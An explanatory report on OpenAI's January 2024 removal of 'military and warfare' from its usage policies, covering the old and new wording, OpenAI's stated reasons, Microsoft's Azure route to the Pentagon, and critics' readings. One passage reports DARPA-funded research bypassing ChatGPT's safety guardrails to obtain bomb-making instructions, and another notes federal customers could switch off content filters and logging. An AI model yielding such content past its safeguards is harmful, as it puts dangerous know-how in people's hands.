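# OpenAI's January 2024 removal of the "military and warfare" ban from its usage policies

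## What did OpenAI's policy say before and after 10 January 2024?

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, publishes usage policies, which are public rules on how people may use its products. Until 10 January 2024, its list of banned uses included "military and warfare". On that day, OpenAI published a new version that still banned developing or using weapons but no longer mentioned the military. The Intercept, an American investigative news site, revealed the deletion two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*.

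Most companies that build large AI models have rules of this kind. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the rules of 30 developers and counted 127 different restrictions, though only seven developers mentioned weapons explicitly. Developers write the rules into their terms of service or licences, so anyone who accepts the terms is contractually bound by the rules. OpenAI's terms of 14 March 2023 forbade users to violate the usage policies (OpenAI, 2023). Its *Business Terms* also incorporate the policies by name, so they bind organisations that use the API, the interface through which programmers build OpenAI's models into their own software. It is less clear which rules apply to customers who reach the models through another firm, because developers' contracts with resellers often contain their own use restrictions, and Klyman could not establish how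 far those contracts alter the public rules. This matters for military customers because Microsoft, a large defence contractor, resells OpenAI's technology.

In 2023, OpenAI reserved the right to ask a user to make changes and, after repeated or serious violations, to suspend or close the account. In the system card for GPT-4, the safety document that accompanied the model, OpenAI describes using human reviewers and automated classifiers to look for content likely to break the rules. This works tolerably for catching a request for bomb-making instructions, but much less well for enforcing a rule about what kind of institution the customer is, because an army's purchase order looks a lot like a hospital's. Outsiders can't easily check what happens in practice, since Klyman found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies. They therefore had little except the policy's wording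 from which to work out what OpenAI would allow a military to do.

### The old text

The page that OpenAI replaced in January 2024 dates from 15 February 2023, when the company merged its separate rules on use cases and content. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) applied to "all users of OpenAI's models, tools, and services" and listed disallowed uses under fourteen headings, from illegal activity to tailored financial advice. Two of these headings, "Activity that has high risk of physical harm" and "High risk government decision-making", are relevant to military work.

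Each heading had examples under it. *Shadow Alignment* (2023), a machine-learning paper from October of that year, reprints them in a table. Under physical harm there were four:

- weapons development
- military and warfare
- the management or operation of critical infrastructure in energy, transportation and water
- content that promotes self-harm, such as suicide or eating disorders

Under government decision-making there were two, "law enforcement and criminal justice" and "migration and asylum".

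The earlier policy listed "military and warfare" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm, so a lawyer could argue that the clause covered only dangerous military activity and not, for example, an army's payroll. The plainer reading is that OpenAI classed all military activity as high risk, as it did all weapons development, and banned all of it. The Intercept read the clause that way, as a ban that would seem to exclude any official use by the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) or any other state military.

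When asked in 2023, OpenAI did not say whether its policy barred military intelligence analysts from using ChatGPT. In March of that year Phillip Chudoba, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets maps and satellite images for the US military and spy agencies, told a conference that "we're all looking at ChatGPT" as a possible aid to analysts. For *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023), published on 8 May, The Intercept asked OpenAI whether its rules barred such a use. Sam Altman, the chief executive, referred The Intercept to a spokesperson, who answered a question about enforcement with a link to the policy and declined to comment further.

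At least one group of users did have to interpret the clause for their own work. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran simulated wargames in which language models, two of OpenAI's public ones among them, governed eight imaginary nations and chose between actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. Their appendix lists "Military and warfare" among the OpenAI rules that might apply to the study. They concluded that they had complied, mostly because nobody had deployed the system in the real world and so there was little risk of real harm. For them, then, the danger of an activity counted for more than its military subject, which is closer to the lawyer's reading than to the plain one. (They also had OpenAI's approval through a programme for researchers, so the case never tested the clause.)

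The same appendix has excerpts from the rules of two competitors, Meta and Anthropic. Meta banned the use of its Llama 2 model for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications", which is even broader than OpenAI's wording. The excerpts from Anthropic's policy cover violence and the design or distribution of weapons but don't mention the military. So OpenAI was not alone in banning military use at the start of 2024, but such bans were not standard in the industry.

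### When the military clause first appeared

The earliest dated quotation of the clause is in The Intercept of 8 May 2023. The words were still in the policy in October 2023, when *Shadow Alignment* came out, and they appear in the appendix to a paper that Rivera and colleagues posted on 7 January 2024, three days before the rewrite.

It is unclear how much older the clause is. The physical-harm heading was already on the page on 15 February 2023, and in its note for that day OpenAI promised "more specific guidance" on what it disallowed in high-risk industries. This would be consistent with OpenAI adding the clause in February, but the February copy shows the headings without the examples under them. The dated changelog at the foot of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has no entry between February 2023 and January 2024, so if OpenAI added or reworded examples in spring 2023, it did not log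 the change.

There is even less evidence for 2021 and 2022. OpenAI had "use case guidelines", later called "usage guidelines", and reviewed applications individually for most of that period. Packt's *Understanding use case guidelines*, a chapter in a programming handbook on GPT-3, told developers that every application needed approval before launch and that they could only find out whether OpenAI would allow theirs by submitting it for review. Developers no longer had to wait for approval from October 2022, or register their applications from that November. While the review lasted, OpenAI could reject a military customer even without a published rule against military work.

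The guidelines contained a list of disallowed uses by November 2021, when the changelog records edits to it. The available copies do not show whether that list included an earlier version of the military clause. No changelog entry from those years mentions the military, but neither does the entry for the day OpenAI deleted the clause, so this is weak evidence that no earlier version existed.

### The new text

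OpenAI reorganised the whole page on 10 January 2024. Bai (2024) recorded the change in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks revisions to companies' terms. Bai found that three lists had replaced the original one. The first contained "universal" rules for everybody, the second covered people who build on the API or make GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT), and the third covered the GPT Store, where makers of GPTs offer them to the public.

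The policy's opening also took a new tone, starting from users' "flexibility" to use the services as they wished, so long as they obeyed the law and did not harm themselves or anyone else. One of the universal rules was "Don't use our service to harm yourself or others". *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reprints the rule's examples. They forbid users to "develop or use weapons", to injure other people, to destroy property, to encourage suicide or self-harm, and to carry out "unauthorized activities" that breach the security of a service or system. The weapons clause is wider than its predecessor in one respect, because the old item covered only the development of weapons and the new one also covers their use.

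A separate rule prohibited high-stakes automated decisions in domains that affect a person's rights or well-being. It was apparently on the list for builders, so it may not have applied to people who simply used ChatGPT. The rule gave eleven examples of these domains: law enforcement, migration, credit, insurance, jobs, housing, education, essential services, social scoring, the running of critical infrastructure and the safety components of products. National security was not among them, though it does appear in the corresponding list in OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025). Because the domains were only examples, the omission did not exempt national security outright, but nothing in the rule specifically addressed militaries.

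The new text keeps three of the four examples listed under the old physical-harm heading. Self-harm and weapons became examples in the rule against harm, and critical infrastructure moved to the rule on automated decisions. Nothing in the new text replaces the fourth example, "military and warfare."

OpenAI also loosened its rules on law enforcement and migration. The old policy listed both under a ban on all high-risk government decision-making, while the new one mentions them only in connection with automated decisions. A police force that used a model to prepare a decision for an officer was much more likely to violate the old policy than the new one.

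### How the deletion came to light

OpenAI did not announce any of this as a change of position. The full changelog entry for 10 January 2024 reads: "We've updated our Usage Policies to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance." A notice quoted that month by The Independent, a British newspaper, was nearly identical, with "more readable" in place of "clearer". Neither gave readers a reason to look for a missing ban. Bai, a specialist, wrote in a summary that the universal list "integrated the preexisting restrictions" with some rephrasing and new examples, which is a fair description of most of the list but overlooks the military clause.

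The Intercept was better placed to notice the deletion because it had quoted the clause and pressed OpenAI about it eight months earlier. Its 12 January article compared the old and new wording and described the deletion as unannounced and part of a major rewrite with many other substantial changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* reproduced screenshots of both versions, so more than one outlet documented the deletion, and OpenAI did not dispute it.

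Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, declined to tell the reporters whether the rule against harm covered all military use, but confirmed that the rule's examples, including weapons, applied to the military as well as everyone else. OpenAI also gave reasons for the rewrite, some of them in a statement that The Intercept added on 16 January.

### Five military tasks under both texts

This table shows the practical difference for particular jobs. The readings are based only on the policy's wording, with the military clause taken in its plain sense.

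| Task | Until 10 January 2024 | From 10 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement paperwork | The military clause applies | No clause applies, though the text is unclear if the purchase is of weapons |
| Finding flaws in open-source software | The military clause applies if the work is for a military | No clause applies, unless someone goes on to break into a system |
| Summarising intelligence | The military clause applies to a military agency; unclear for a civilian one | No clause applies to the summary itself |
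| Ranking targets | The military clause applies | Unclear |
| Writing missile guidance code | The weapons development item and the military clause both apply | The weapons clause applies |

OpenAI's policy banned developing weapons both before and after 10 January 2024. The ban clearly covered writing missile guidance code, because guidance software is part of the missile.

The old and new policies can give opposite answers on procurement. The old one barred a supply officer from using ChatGPT to draft an order for boots, because that is military activity. The new one allows it, because the order harms nobody. This example is realistic, since The Intercept found custom bots on OpenAI's own platform which suggested that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT to speed up paperwork. An order for artillery shells is harder to classify under the new policy. The January 2024 text banned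 developing and using weapons but did not mention buying them, though a later version adds the word "procurement". The general rule against harming others could be read to cover the order, but that reading would also ban a good deal of ordinary military administration, which OpenAI probably did not intend.

The old text allowed a university to use a model to find security holes in freely available code so that its maintainers could repair them, but it barred a defence ministry from doing so, even if the work and its effect were the same. The new text restricts acts regardless of the client. Both may search public code for this purpose, since that involves no break-in, but the words on unauthorized activities cover using a flaw to enter someone else's network without permission. The new text is less clear about an agency that finds a flaw and secretly keeps it for later. Whether that counts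 as developing a weapon depends on whether a means of attacking computers is a weapon, and OpenAI did not define the term.

The old policy was somewhat unclear about intelligence work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency belongs to the Pentagon, so the military clause covered it, and The Intercept thought that the ban on high-risk government decision-making did too. The Central Intelligence Agency is a civilian body. To bar it from summarising reports with ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had to interpret "military and warfare" broadly or rely on the ban on government decision-making, whose two examples were about policing and migration. The new policy permits such summaries because they are not weapons and injure no one, and the rule on automated decisions does not apply while an analyst reads the summary and decides what to do.

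The remaining case is target ranking, where a model sorts a list of people or buildings by military value and an officer chooses which to strike. The old military clause covered this on any reading, including the lawyer's. Three parts of the new text might cover it, but each has a gap. The weapons clause applies if ranking targets is part of using a weapon, but the model doesn't fire the weapon, and the person who does may be several steps away. The words on injuring others and destroying property apply if contributing to the harm is enough, but OpenAI did not specify how direct the contribution has to be. The rule on automated decisions would cover a system that selected targets by itself, because a strike affects a person's well-being. That rule doesn't apply when an officer approves each choice, even if the officer approves everything on the list.

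## Why did OpenAI say it changed the wording, and do the reasons hold?

OpenAI gave two reasons for the change in January 2024. It first said it wanted rules ordinary people could understand, which explains very little about why it deleted the words "military and warfare". Within days it added that the old policy had made it unclear whether some military work it approved of was allowed, above all a cybersecurity project with the Pentagon. That explains why OpenAI would want to change the military clause, but not why it removed the clause altogether.

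### Readability

Niko Felix, the OpenAI spokesperson, told The Intercept by email that the company wanted "universal principles that are both easy to remember and apply", because its tools had "everyday users who can now also build GPTs". Felix's example was "Don't harm others", which is broad but easy to grasp.

The timing supports this. OpenAI opened the GPT Store on the day it published the new policy, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT Store for custom chatbots and new ChatGPT subscription* (2024). OpenAI wrote in *Introducing the GPT Store* that users had made more than 3 million GPTs in two months and that making one took no coding skills. It asked anyone who wanted to share a GPT in the store to review the "latest usage policies" first. Many of these people had presumably never read a usage policy, and fourteen headings of disallowed uses was a lot for them to read.

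But "military and warfare" is three words long, and almost everyone understands it. OpenAI could have put it next to weapons in the examples under the harm rule without making the page harder to read. The new policy is detailed elsewhere, with eleven domains listed under automated decisions alone. Readability explains the new layout, but not why OpenAI removed this item and kept the other three under the same heading.

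Felix also would not say whether the harm rule covered all military use, so a supply clerk or an intelligence analyst could not tell whether it applied to their work. If OpenAI would not apply its own rule to such an obvious question, the rule was perhaps not so easy to apply.

### National security work

The second explanation was public by 14 January, when Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* added a statement from the company. OpenAI said that there were "national security use cases that align with our mission". For example, it was "already working with DARPA", the Pentagon's research funding agency, to encourage new tools for securing open-source software. OpenAI said it "was not clear whether these beneficial use cases would have been allowed" under the old policy, so it made the update "to provide clarity and the ability to have these discussions".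 A CNBC report carried by NBC San Diego paraphrases a spokesperson more bluntly, saying that OpenAI wanted to provide clarity and to allow the military uses it agrees with.

Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, went further in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 16 January. She said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) that the company had had "what was essentially a blanket prohibition on military" and that "many people thought that would prohibit many of these use cases". She named the cybersecurity work and some initial talks with the US government about preventing suicide among veterans. In a fuller report of the interview in Stars and Stripes, a newspaper that covers the US armed forces, she gave no details of either project. Asked whether the US had requested that OpenAI restrict its cooperation with foreign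 militaries, she said no, but added that the company was concentrating on American security agencies and that "democracies need to be in the lead on this technology". Her point about democracies is a reason to work with some armed forces whether or not the old rule was clear.

Her description of the rule is also hard to reconcile with the written statement. If OpenAI had a blanket prohibition, the rule was clear and covered a project with a Pentagon agency. Perhaps OpenAI wrote a blanket ban but meant something narrower, and outsiders took it literally. In that case, outsiders read the words correctly, and OpenAI relaxed the rule as well as clarifying it when it deleted them.

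### The AI Cyber Challenge

The DARPA project is the best evidence for OpenAI's account. DARPA (2023) announced the AI Cyber Challenge on 9 August 2023 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. The two-year contest asked teams to build AI systems that automatically find and fix software flaws, especially in the code behind critical infrastructure such as power grids. Much of that code is open source and maintained by volunteers. Up to 20 teams would advance to a semifinal in 2024, and up to five of those to a final in 2025. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America’s Critical Software* (2023) put the prizes at almost $20 million, with another $7 million to help small businesses compete.

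OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were in the project from the start and agreed to provide their models and expertise to the contestants. So OpenAI was not building a system for the Pentagon, and the users of its models would mostly be private teams working on widely used code. The Open Source Security Foundation, a civilian body, was to help put the winning software to use.

Whether the military clause forbade work on the contest depends on how the clause is read. On the plain reading it did, because DARPA, which ran the contest, is part of the Pentagon. On the lawyer's reading it did not, because repairing a web server carries no high risk of physical harm. Both readings are defensible, and OpenAI was right to say that the old text did not settle the matter. The veterans' project is a similar case, since veterans have left the armed forces and it is hard to see a suicide prevention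 tool as "warfare".

The Washington Times (2024) also supports OpenAI's explanation. It reported that the company rewrote its rules so that its work with the Pentagon could proceed, amid confusion about whether the projects violated the rules, though the article does not say who was confused. In October 2023, Alvaro Velasquez, a DARPA programme manager, said that research he had funded could bypass the safety guardrails of language models and had got ChatGPT to explain how to make a bomb. When the newspaper asked whether DARPA had broken OpenAI's rules, the company replied with its general statement about clarity.

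However, the doubt had not stopped OpenAI from joining the contest publicly, in a White House announcement, five months before it changed the policy. Either it thought that the clause allowed the project or it went ahead without deciding. The qualifying round was due in spring 2024, and contestants would want to know whether they could use OpenAI's models. That was one practical reason to decide early that year, though OpenAI did not mention it. But "the ability to have these discussions" is an odd thing to need for a collaboration already under way. The phrase makes more sense if OpenAI had other military work in mind.

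### What OpenAI did when people asked

If the old rule was unclear, only OpenAI could have clarified it. It had a chance to do so in May 2023, when The Intercept asked about military intelligence analysts, but it replied with only a link to the policy. The reporters called the policy "a remarkably strong, clear document" by industry standards.

The non-answer is weak evidence in either direction. OpenAI may not have worked out what its rule meant, or it could equally have known the answer was no and not wanted to turn away a large customer. Press offices also often refuse hypothetical questions. The non-answer does show that OpenAI knew by May 2023 that people were asking about the clause, and it then left the wording unchanged for eight months.

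### The route through Microsoft

Meanwhile, in June 2023, Microsoft announced in *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government* that US government customers of its cloud could now use GPT-4 and GPT-3 through Azure OpenAI, its own service for OpenAI's models, for tasks such as summarising field reports. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI’s GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023) reported that an official at the Defense Technical Information Center, a part of the Pentagon that collects and shares military research, had confirmed that the centre would experiment with the models. A Pentagon body's plan to use OpenAI's technology was therefore public seven months before the policy change.

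It is less certain that the Pentagon went on to do so in 2023. Wired reported in March 2026 that it had, citing unnamed sources, in an article summarised in Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*. Microsoft confirmed on the record only that Azure OpenAI became available to the US government in 2023 and was subject to Microsoft's terms, and did not say when the Pentagon gained access. The report is quite believable given what the official told Bloomberg at the time, but it does not establish how much testing took place or what it was for.

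Microsoft has consistently said that its own policies would apply if the Pentagon used OpenAI's tools through a Microsoft contract, a position it gave in The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024). In November 2024, Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* did not ban military use, though it required human oversight of decisions that could injure someone. The 2023 wording may have been different.

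OpenAI's own documents leave it unclear whether the ban applied to Microsoft's Azure customers. Its business terms of August 2023 bound customers who signed up for OpenAI's services, and Azure customers had not. But the usage policies of the time applied to all users of OpenAI's models, and someone running GPT-4 on Microsoft's servers is surely a user of the model. The journalist Jack Poulson put the question to both companies. According to his *'Your AI is Your Rifle'* (2024), OpenAI answered that it did not offer opt-outs from its usage policies and that he would need to ask Microsoft about Microsoft's policies. Microsoft would not comment on whether its military business had violated the clause. In practice, Microsoft behaved as if the clause did not bind its customers, and there is no public sign that OpenAI objected.

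The clause would have been hard to enforce on this route anyway. Nehemiah Kuhns, a Microsoft technology specialist, said on a podcast in September 2023 that Microsoft had agreed to let federal customers opt out of some of the guardrails on Azure OpenAI. Microsoft described part of this arrangement in its June announcement. Eligible customers could apply to change the content filters and switch off data logging, after which Microsoft would not store their prompts or the model's answers. Without those records, neither company could easily have checked what a military customer was doing.

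The clearest conflict with the clause came on 17 October 2023, when Kuhns gave a presentation called "Generative AI with DoD Data" at a training seminar that the US Space Force hosted in Los Angeles. On one slide, Kuhns proposed using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make pictures for training battle management systems. Commanders use these systems to follow a battle and coordinate troop movements, artillery fire and air strikes. Poulson found that Kuhns also suggested, on the same slide, using Azure OpenAI to analyse images and video for surveillance. The old policy unambiguously ruled out battle management, because it is warfare and carries a high risk of physical harm.

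Microsoft told The Intercept that this was a potential use and that it had not begun any such work, although the slide called the uses "common". Liz Bourgeous, an OpenAI spokesperson, said in April 2024 that OpenAI had no part in the presentation, had sold no tools to the Pentagon, and had not talked to US defence agencies about the uses on the slide. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI was at the seminar. The Intercept lists it among the presenters, while Poulson, who discovered the files, mentions only Microsoft, Palantir and Scale AI.

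If Microsoft's customers were already working under Microsoft's terms, deleting the clause in January made little difference to them. It mainly changed what OpenAI could do directly with the Pentagon.

### Would a narrower change have been enough?

If doubt about the DARPA contest had been OpenAI's only problem, it could have kept the ban and added a sentence exempting defensive cybersecurity to make the rule clear. Or it could have considered projects for approval one at a time, as it did with every application until 2022. The OpenAI policy in force from November 2026 again allows case-by-case exceptions for specific partners, with national security as an example.

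A fair reply is that an exemption for cybersecurity would not have covered the veterans' project, or an army hospital that wanted help with its appointment letters. Each would have needed another exemption, and a broad ban with a growing list of exceptions is hard for the public to follow. It is simpler to ban the harmful acts, whoever the customer is. On this view, OpenAI's two explanations in January 2024 fit together fairly well.

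Other facts count in OpenAI's favour. The DARPA project was real, defensive and public long before anyone asked about the deletion. OpenAI acknowledged its interest in national security work within four days of the change, and Makanju publicly described the old rule in terms its critics could have used. If Bourgeous's statement is accurate, the company had still sold nothing to the Pentagon three months later, which makes it less likely that a finished deal prompted the rewrite. OpenAI's explanation also stayed consistent. When it set out its approach to national security in October 2024, it again gave the DARPA work as its example.

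Still, the argument from clarity only works for the harmless cases, which the new text resolves by allowing them. For dangerous ones, such as ranking targets, the change replaced a clear rule with an unclear one. A wish for clarity also doesn't explain why the changelog left out the most important change on the page, or why Felix would not say how far the harm rule went. OpenAI more likely wanted to permit a range of military work whose limits it had not yet settled, and the DARPA contest was probably the easiest part to defend. Makanju and the spokesperson who talked to CNBC came close to saying this.

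## How did critics and the press read the change?

Most of the expert criticism came from three people whom The Intercept asked to review the new policy. Heidy Khlaaf thought it put legality before safety, Lucy Suchman thought a ban on weapons alone could still allow support for warfare, and Sarah Myers West thought the policy was vague and badly timed. Suchman's argument is the hardest to answer, because she identified work that is close to killing and that the new text doesn't clearly forbid. Much of the press read the change as a turn towards defence business. That was a fair inference from the wording, though reporters had little other evidence in the first few days.

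### Khlaaf on law and safety

Khlaaf was engineering director at Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and had done safety work at OpenAI. She told The Intercept that the old policy plainly disallowed military activity, while the new one "emphasizes flexibility and compliance with the law". Much of what armies do is lawful, including making weapons, so requiring them to obey the law doesn't restrain them much. She added that language models are biased, inaccurate and prone to inventing facts, and that using them in war "can only lead to imprecise and biased operations" that would probably harm more civilians.

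One reply is that the new policy requires more than legality. It also bars users from harming others, and OpenAI said the examples under that rule applied to militaries too. A lawful air strike still injures people, so the policy would seem to forbid using ChatGPT to carry one out. This answers Khlaaf on direct harm, but it is a weaker answer on indirect contributions, because OpenAI would not say how broadly the rule applied.

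Khlaaf's point about errors depends on the task. If a model invents a fact in a draft memo, somebody has to correct it, but the same mistake in a list of targets could kill people. Her phrase "can only" is too strong even for operations, because people can check a model's output, and its errors would have to be compared with the ones people make. Still, the Pentagon had similar doubts. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defence, said in November 2023 that most commercial AI products were not yet mature enough to comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles. Her remark supports Khlaaf's premise, but it also suggests that the Pentagon would not have rushed these models into combat.

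### What the 2022 hazard paper said

Khlaaf also argued that OpenAI knew the dangers of military use, and The Intercept cited a paper she had written with four OpenAI researchers. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) first assesses what Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote computer code, could do and then lists ways it might cause harm. It rates each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The probability scale comes from a Pentagon safety standard.

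One hazard is that someone gives Codex a general description of an aerospace or weapons system and Codex successfully writes part of the software. This could make it easier for hostile states or political groups to build systems that kill civilians and soldiers. Khlaaf and colleagues rated this risk 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could only handle narrow and tightly specified tasks. On their scale, a 1E risk is acceptable once management has reviewed it. They wrote that the risk was "not high" for the current Codex but might grow as the model improved. They therefore recommended limiting how much users could generate and continuously testing the model's capabilities.

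The Independent and Army Technology, a defence trade publication, both loosely described the paper as a warning about using language models for warfare. The weapons hazard in the paper is that malicious people could use a code generator to build weapons, which the weapons clause still banned after January 2024. The paper doesn't discuss an army using a chatbot to plan or administer its work. It therefore shows that OpenAI's researchers had thought about military dangers, but it is weaker evidence that deleting the military clause made those dangers worse.

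A less conspicuous passage fits Khlaaf's objection better. In it, the researchers warned that people may trust a model's output too much and overlook details that matter for safety, which they called "falling asleep at the wheel". An officer who approves every target a model suggests would be doing this. The low probability rating was also out of date by 2024, since it was based on Codex's weaknesses and OpenAI was by then selling GPT-4, which was much better at programming.

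### Suchman on weapons and command systems

Suchman, an emeritus professor at Lancaster University who has studied AI since the 1970s, belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. She noted that the new text named weapons but not warfare. She said this would let OpenAI support a military's "operational infrastructures" as long as the work was not weapons development, narrowly defined. But a weapon is part of a larger system of people and machines that includes command and control, which is how commanders follow events and give orders. She thought it would be "disingenuous" for a company to help run that system while claiming no involvement with weapons.

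Semafor, an American news site, gave an example from the war in Ukraine. Ukraine used software that analyses large amounts of data to notify artillery crews quickly of nearby Russian targets, which let the crews fire much faster. The software isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense, but the guns would have hit fewer targets without it. A company could supply similar software and argue that it had obeyed the weapons clause.

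The argument is hard to limit, because payroll, boots and weather forecasts also keep an army fighting. The Intercept drew the broad conclusion that even non-violent uses would aid "an institution whose main purpose is lethality". By that standard, a company that sells word processors to the Pentagon is involved in its wars. Most people would accept that paying a soldier differs from telling a gun crew where to aim, and a policy can distinguish between the two. Suchman's objection still holds, because she specifically mentioned command and control and the new policy didn't make that distinction. Its wording on injuring others might cover the Ukrainian software, but only if OpenAI chose to interpret it that way.

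### Myers West on vagueness, enforcement and Gaza

Myers West was managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and had been an AI policy analyst at the US Federal Trade Commission. She said the new language "remains vague and raises questions about how OpenAI intends to approach enforcement". OpenAI's statements that week support her point about vagueness. In the statement that Engadget published, the company said its policy did not allow "communications surveillance", but the examples under the harm rule don't mention it.

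Enforcement was hardly better under the old policy. The Intercept tried in 2023 to find out whether OpenAI would enforce the military clause but couldn't, so deleting it may have changed little in practice. A clear rule is still useful when the company doesn't visibly enforce it, because outsiders can point to a breach and ask for an explanation.

She said that because AI systems were being used in "the targeting of civilians in Gaza", it was "a notable moment" to remove the words. She did not say that anyone was using OpenAI's models there, or that the war had prompted the change. OpenAI could reply that it rewrote the page for the GPT Store and that any date would have fallen during some war. But it removed the word "warfare" while AI targeting was in the news, without saying publicly what it would refuse to do in a case like Gaza. It is fair to criticise the company's judgement for that,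 but we can't infer its motives from the date.

Other outlets repeated this remark more than anything else the three experts said. It appears in The Independent, Army Technology and Tangermann's article for the technology site Futurism, *OpenAI Axes Ban on Military Contracts, Reveals Deal With Pentagon*. Fewer experts had therefore examined the policy than the volume of critical coverage suggests.

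### A changed rule and a missing notice

Many reports complained both that OpenAI had relaxed its rule and that it had done so without telling anyone. The Intercept wrote that OpenAI "quietly" deleted the ban, and The Independent, CNBC (on NBC San Diego) and The Information, a technology news site, used the same word. Tangermann wrote that the company had been "caught", implying that it was hiding something.

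Someone can accept one of these complaints and reject the other. A supporter of military work might still think customers deserved to know about the deletion. A full and prominent announcement would not have satisfied Suchman, who objected to what the new rule allowed.

The complaint about notice is partly right, since OpenAI announced the rewrite but not the deletion. It is unclear whether the omission was deliberate. OpenAI dated the new version and published it on a page that journalists had already quoted, which would have been a poor way to keep the deletion secret, but it may have hoped that few people would compare the texts.

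### How the outlets framed it

The Intercept presented the deletion as a softening of OpenAI's stance on doing business with militaries, and pointed out that Pentagon work would be extremely lucrative. Its evidence was the policy's wording, OpenAI's refusal to clarify it, and signs of interest from the Pentagon. Kimberly Sablon, a Pentagon official in charge of trusted AI, had told a conference in 2023 that there was "a lot of good" in how the department could use large language models. This did not yet show that OpenAI wanted the Pentagon's business.

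A few days later, The Information ran an article by Stephanie Palazzolo with the headline "ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You". The article itself was more cautious, and said only that the narrower rule could let OpenAI enter the defence market. Palazzolo gave analysing data and writing software as examples of what the military could now do with OpenAI's models. She also mentioned a task force on generative AI that the Pentagon had set up in August 2023, which was further evidence of demand.

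Reporters had better evidence from 16 January, when OpenAI's Anna Makanju spoke at Davos about the company's work with the Pentagon. Semafor then called the work "a dramatic change" from the earlier ban. CNBC wrote that the shift came as OpenAI "begins to work" with the Pentagon, although OpenAI had publicly joined the AI Cyber Challenge five months earlier. Tangermann's headline made the strongest claim and had the least evidence for it. The old policy banned military uses but did not mention contracts. The "deal" was only the cybersecurity work and the talks about veterans, and nobody had reported a sale.

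The Washington Times reported that the Pentagon work came before the policy rewrite, which fits the dates of the cybersecurity project better than CNBC's version does. The newspaper saw the change as typical of an industry eager to help the US military while China pursued its own AI programmes.

The defence press was calmer. Stars and Stripes (2024) opened with the veterans' project and didn't mention the deleted ban until its third paragraph, where it said OpenAI had changed the wording "to provide more nuance". This order made the project sound like the main story, though Makanju had said only that OpenAI was exploring whether it could help veterans. Army Technology led with the deletion, followed immediately by OpenAI's explanation, but it also covered the criticism, so its account was fairly balanced.

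### The case in favour

Few named people outside OpenAI defended the change at the time. Makanju defended it for the company, saying that some military-affiliated work was "aligned with what we want to see in the world" and that democracies should lead in AI. The reasoning behind the second point is presumably that authoritarian states will give their armed forces AI no matter what American companies do, so a refusal by those companies would only weaken democracies. This is a serious argument for helping with cyber defence. But it would also justify building weapons, which OpenAI still said it would not allow, so it can't be used to decide where the limit should be.

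Fox Walker, an analyst at the research company GlobalData, defended the change on practical grounds in Army Technology. Walker said that AI could assist military leaders in many areas "without causing harm to others or creating new weapons", and mentioned budgeting tools, non-lethal technology and the development of military strategy. A ban that covers budgeting is hard to justify on grounds of physical harm, but strategy is a much weaker example because planning a campaign involves planning the use of force. Walker also expected the new rules to spread AI further in defence, as the critics did.

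Hicks said the Pentagon had found more than 180 instances where generative AI could be useful. The Washington Times does not report how many of them were clerical, so the figure shows the size of the demand but not how much of it was for harmless work.

Supporters could also say that OpenAI was catching up with its industry. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Semafor called the protests the high point of Silicon Valley's opposition to the Pentagon and noted that Google had since earned hundreds of millions of dollars from defence contracts. It attributed the industry's change in attitude to tension with China, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the Pentagon's efforts to win over start-ups. Its technology editor, Reed Albergotti, called the result "techno-patriotism".

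This explains why OpenAI could expect less resistance than Google had met, but other companies' behaviour doesn't make the decision right. The comparison also supports Suchman's argument, because Google's staff objected to software that interpreted images, not to a weapon, and OpenAI's January 2024 text would not clearly have ruled out the same work.

### Users and staff

There is very little evidence of what OpenAI's employees thought of the change in January 2024. Semafor relayed a warning from The Information that it might revive the internal dispute over safety that had contributed to Altman's brief dismissal as chief executive in November 2023, but neither Semafor nor The Intercept quoted an employee who objected. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the company spent months considering whether staff would accept a later Pentagon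 deployment. Management was clearly worried about staff opinion by then, but this doesn't show what employees felt two years earlier.

Evidence about users is just as thin. Semafor mentioned alarm among "AI safety advocates" without naming any, and there seems to be no poll on the change or count of customers who left over it. The best-documented public reaction was a protest a month later. On 12 February, dozens of people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and urged its engineers to quit, according to VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*. The protest was organised by Pause AI and No AGI, activist groups that oppose developing artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

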